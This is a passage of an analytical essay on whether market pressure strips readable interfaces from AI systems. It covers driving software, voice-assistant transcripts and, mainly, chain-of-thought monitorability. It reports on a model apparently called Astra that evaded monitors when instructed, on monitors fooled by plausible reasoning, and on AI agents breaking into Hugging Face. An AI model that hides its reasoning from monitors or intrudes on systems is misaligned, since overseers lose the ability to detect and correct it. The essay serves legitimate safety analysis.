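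Waymo's explanations also serve its interests. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with 15 years of testing. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents the 2025 account as an attempt to build trust after Waymo's cars had killed several pets. A company under scrutiny has a reason to describe its system as inspectable whether or not the structure makes much difference.

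Tesla and the British start-up Wayve have the opposite incentive. Both emphasise the simplicity of a single network and expect the bitter lesson to prove them right, and investors have rewarded the pitch. But Wayve's own system diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which may resemble Waymo's encoder, according to Understanding AI. The article concludes that the real differences are probably smaller than either side admits.

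### Voice assistants and the transcript

A voice assistant can contain one of the most readable interfaces in any AI product, a plain text transcript. In the older design, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. The transcript is the language model's only source of information about the user's speech. If the assistant books a table for 15 people when the user said 50, anyone can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake.

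The transcript also loses information. "Fine" can express agreement or irritation, but it is transcribed the same way. The words alone don't show whether the speaker is a child, or whether someone in the background is giving the answers. The end-to-end alternative, a speech-to-speech model, takes in and produces audio directly, so it can use all of this information. A better recogniser can't remove that advantage as long as the interface carries only words.

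Delay has been the more obvious difference. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said ChatGPT's earlier three-model voice mode took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o could respond to audio in an average of 0.32 seconds. People notice a pause of several seconds in a conversation, so every user sees this difference.

The transcript can't account for the whole difference. The two older figures come from the same three-stage design, and the choice of language model alone changes the delay by 2.6 seconds. Engineers can also let the stages overlap. For instance, the system can start speaking the first sentence of a reply while the model is still writing the second.

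Direct models were at first less accurate than products that convert speech to text, because those products can use the strongest text model available. But direct models improved quickly. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its new speech-to-speech model answered 82.8% of questions correctly on a test of reasoning from audio, compared with 65.6% for its December 2024 model. Products that use a text interface may therefore lose their accuracy advantage as direct models catch up.

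A product can still display a transcript when the main model doesn't use one. Developers who use OpenAI's speech-to-speech interface can request a transcript of what the user said, but a separate model produces it, and OpenAI has warned developers in its documentation to treat it as a rough guide to how the main model interpreted the speech. If the assistant books for 15 and the transcript reads 50, developers can no longer tell from the transcript where the mistake happened. The readable text used to be a step in the computation and is now a description produced alongside it. The same may have happened to the objects on Tesla's old display.

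These figures date from 2024 and 2025 and come from one company that sells the faster design. They show a strong reason to remove the transcript from voice products, but they measure what the models can do, not how many assistants in use have dropped it. A company that runs a telephone helpline may prefer text because it needs records, wants to check a reply before the caller hears it, or wants to change language models without replacing the whole system.

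### Removal, bypass and other causes

The pattern across the cases depends on where the constraint was.

| Constraint | What happened | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen interfaces in Tesla's software | Removal | Hard to write driving judgments into code |
| Drawn objects on Tesla's display | Replacement by generated video | Less computation, and a view of planned turns |
| Hand-chosen object fields at Waymo | Bypass through learned embeddings | No list of variables is sufficient |
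| Waymo's check on proposed paths | Persistence | Safety without a human driver |
| Transcript inside a voice assistant | Removal in speech-to-speech models | Delay and lost tone of voice |

Companies have mostly dropped interfaces that limited what a network could use, including the company that argues most strongly for structure. This fits the narrower form of the bitter lesson objection, which says that a restriction becomes a greater handicap when it rules out good solutions. Checks on the output have survived more often, since they leave the network free to improve.

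Competition is only one possible cause. The people who made these decisions mostly give technical reasons, and those reasons are good. Dolgov's point about the richness of driving would hold even if Waymo had no competitors. Rivalry may have affected the timing, or made a slower and more inspectable product harder to justify, but Tesla's and Waymo's public statements aren't enough to separate these effects. The clearest sign that competition removes constraints would be a company that wanted to keep a working constraint but dropped it after losing customers, and none of these cases fits.

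Waymo keeps the most structure and leads the robotaxi business, so structure evidently hasn't prevented its success. But a leader may be able to tolerate disadvantages that a challenger can't. Waymo can also easily reverse some of its choices. Its sensor fusion encoder exists partly for speed and precision, and Understanding AI notes that the company could remove it if it stopped adding much value. Structure that a company keeps for performance does little to protect assessability once something else performs better.

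Who is responsible for catching mistakes may explain whether a product keeps its constraints better than the number of rivals does. In a Tesla with supervised FSD, the driver is expected to catch the network's errors. A Waymo car has nobody behind the wheel, so the company has to catch them itself, which makes a checking layer more useful to it. If this explanation is right, Tesla should have more reason to use an onboard check when it lets customers' cars drive without supervision. If it succeeds at large scale without one, it will be harder to justify constraining even the output of a driving system.

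## Readable reasoning, law and buyers as forces that keep constraints

Cars and voice assistants lost their readable interfaces once neural networks worked better without them. Language models still have one, the chain of thought, which is the text they write while working through a problem. Developers adopted it because it makes models better at hard problems, then found they could also read it to catch misbehaviour. If models learn to reason as well without text, developers will no longer need it for performance, and it will remain only if they, their customers or the law require it.

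### Why models reason in text

A language model sends its input up through a stack of layers and outputs one token at the top. The next pass starts again at the bottom, with that token added to the input. Later passes can look up intermediate results from earlier ones, but only from layers below the one they have reached. So only the token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

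This limits how much a model can work out before it writes something down. Suppose a problem needs $S$ layers of processing in succession and the model has $D$ layers. The model needs at least $\lceil S/D \rceil$ passes, so before the last one it has to write at least

$$\lceil S/D \rceil - 1$$

tokens. If $S$ is 1,000, that means nine tokens for a model with 100 layers and four for one with 200. Real models often write thousands, but the minimum shows why hard problems force some of the reasoning into the open. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly describes written reasoning as a necessary part of the computation when a task is difficult enough.

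This works like an information-flow constraint, though nobody designed it as one. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. The constraint is looser than a concept bottleneck because each pass includes much unlabelled computation, and nothing guarantees that the model uses words the way a reader understands them.

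### Reasoning in vectors

In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors back to itself instead of words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced a version called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). Hao and colleagues found that one vector can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

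Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, used a different approach called recurrent depth, in which the model runs a block of layers several times before it outputs a token. If a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, the input passes through eight layers instead of four.

The main attraction of latent reasoning is that it takes less compute. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) times two earlier methods, CODI and PCCoT, and its own, FLaRe, on a single GPU. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) presents LOTUS and tests it on the GSM8K maths problems. *LaTER* (2026) lets a model explore in vectors before it writes out and checks its answer. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender system that compresses about 2,840 tokens of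 reasoning into ten vectors.

| Method | Task | Result compared with written reasoning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Maths questions | 94% of its accuracy | 2.0 times as fast |
| PCCoT | Maths questions | 91% of its accuracy | 3.9 times as fast |
| FLaRe | Maths questions | 97% of its accuracy | 3.9 times as fast |
| LOTUS (3 billion parameters) | GSM8K | About equal | Reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times as fast |
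| LaTER (14 billion parameters) | AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest | 80.0% correct, against 70.0% | 33% fewer tokens |
| RecGPT-V3 | Recommendations | Similar quality | 3.5 times as fast |

*LoRi* (2026) reports speedups of five to seven times on models with one to eight billion parameters. These are large savings, but the models are small and most of the tasks are school maths. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so LaTER's ten-point lead amounts to three problems. LaTER also returns to text for checking, because purely latent computation can do worse on tasks that need exact symbolic steps.

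Making models larger hasn't clearly favoured the unreadable methods either. According to the LOTUS paper, earlier latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. LOTUS closed that gap, but only in models of up to three billion parameters.

### How far OpenAI has gone

No leading laboratory is known to have replaced written reasoning in a released model. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, part of which uses recurrent depth, according to a report by The Information at the start of September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, writes that the design had a commercial motive, because business customers were complaining about the price of frontier models. Studies had found that such looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

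OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) points out in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka, who is less worried, argues that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that building a larger model would have the same effect. The formula above supports him because it treats extra layers the same whether they are new or reused.

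But depth is a poor guide to how much a model can do without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of the tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. Redwood Research, a safety research group, has proposed tracking how much successive computation a system can do without passing through natural language. Astra's results suggest that developers should report this figure alongside tests of what the model can do.

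Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why OpenAI didn't loop the layers until the model had an answer. Each extra loop uses computation that could have generated more tokens. Models also learned to think in steps partly by reading human text, and nobody yet knows how to train them to reason entirely in vectors. Developers use text for now because it performs well, and they would lose that reason if a better method for training vector reasoning appeared.

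Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. Discussing it is far from deploying it, but competition would begin to erode constraints this way.

### Monitorability is already falling

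Researchers had foreseen the risk. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The group included Pachocki and other staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They made a non-binding recommendation that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

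*Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well one model can tell what another did from the record of a task, such as whether it cheated on a coding test. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

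Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models on this measure. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Its actions alone revealed more than its predecessor's did, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still describes preserving monitorability as "a core goal of the research program".

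Monitorability also depends on what training rewards. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the result, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's card says the company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the reasoning. That is weaker than a promise that graders never see it, and there is reason for caution because OpenAI had earlier disclosed that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

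OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two warning signs that models are becoming harder to monitor: how much they can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architectural changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls these signs imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

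This is close to the bitter lesson objection, but researchers in Sutton's cases had to abandon the structure they had built in, whereas here the structure stays and constrains less because a stronger model needs fewer written steps. A developer could compensate by running a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's earlier finding that such a model can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, but it uses more computation, so the readable option costs every customer more.

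The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output, without using a monitor as the judge. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Nobody has shown that it would work on a model like Astra. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new evidence of alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit in the card. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder to monitor in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

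#### What the text is worth

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Kahn reports that reading it was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. This is strong evidence that readable reasoning can be useful, even if incomplete.

Readable reasoning is certainly incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

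Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. In its card, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses, much as experts accepted wrong answers from models that showed their concepts. The result is hard to reconcile with the advantage of readable text found in *Monitoring Monitorability*, unless that advantage depends a good deal on who or what is reading.

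### What the law requires

US credit law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary allows various methods of finding the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed and reporting the largest shortfalls.

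Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for credit use, where people who just passed average 35, and 25 points for length of credit history, where they average 30. The lender would give heavy credit use as the first reason for refusal, because the gap there is larger. The scorecard adds up these points to make its decision, so the reason comes from the same numbers as the decision. An end-to-end model has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution afterwards, and different methods can rank the factors differently.

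The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for giving vague reasons when it denies credit. It added that explanations produced after the decision only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to validate them. So the law makes an opaque model riskier to use, but it doesn't require a constrained one.

The EU AI Act covers design in more detail but doesn't prescribe an architecture. It treats most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Such a system must be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output, and the people overseeing it must be able to override it. Those people must take account of the interpretation tools available, which allows for a separate explanation tool. A concept bottleneck would make compliance easier to demonstrate, but an end-to-end model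 might also comply.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. Those products probably include software like the knee x-ray model. Until then, companies have to guess which designs will satisfy a regulator.

In a 2025 data protection case about a phone company's refusal of a customer on credit grounds, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how an automated system used their data, and that handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company can work that out for an end-to-end model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

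None of these rules was written with a language model's reasoning in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company responds to California's frontier AI law and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It describes processes for assessing and reducing severe risks, so a developer might be able to rely on readable reasoning or on some other safeguard. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. If legislators agree, they will probably have to protect monitorability explicitly, because a duty to give reasons doesn't protect it.

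### What buyers choose

There is little direct evidence about buyers in finance and medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, but the list doesn't show whether named concepts determine a device's output, so nobody can use it to count constrained designs. In finance, the best clue is that FICO asked for a black box in its 2018 competition, which suggests the company saw explanation as something to add to a model and not as a reason to constrain it.

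For language models, price and speed are easier to observe. The RecGPT-V3 team judged latent reasoning a good trade-off for production because it cut processing time by 71% at similar quality. A poor recommendation does little harm, so this is weak evidence of what a hospital would choose, but it does show that a team will give up readable reasoning when nobody needs to read it.

Buyers also don't receive most of the benefit of readable reasoning. The developer uses the full reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and may not share it even with outside testers. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor. Kahn notes that unreadable reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy when they train their models on another company's outputs. A developer therefore has commercial reasons to hide the reasoning from customers and to make it less informative,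 and customers who never see it are unlikely to pay for its quality.

### Promises and pauses

That leaves the developers' own restraint, which their written policies support only weakly because they make it depend on what rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points to a similar clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them.

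Companies' actions that year were more encouraging, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays while their rivals kept working. In July OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer.

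Outside scrutiny has also increased, though less than promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fall short of that pledge. The agreements do cover readable reasoning, since Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert its safeguards.

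A dispute at OpenAI points the other way. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had all co-written the 2025 joint paper. They said they had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable, and believed this was connected to their dismissal. OpenAI denied that the decision was about safety concerns and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to Understanding AI. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but no such commitment existed when the researchers left.

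The pauses are only indirect evidence about architecture. By the earlier estimate, a constraint that raised a model's loss by 0.4% would delay a company by about two weeks. A company that accepts a two-week delay after a security emergency might tolerate such a constraint, but its decision isn't evidence that it would tolerate one that raises the loss by 5% and leaves it six months behind. A constraint also lasts longer than a pause, adding to the cost of every answer for as long as the product exists. And the pauses concerned security and training, so they didn't require anyone to choose a more readable design. In the same months, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, whose reported architecture lets it do more of its reasoning where people can't see it.
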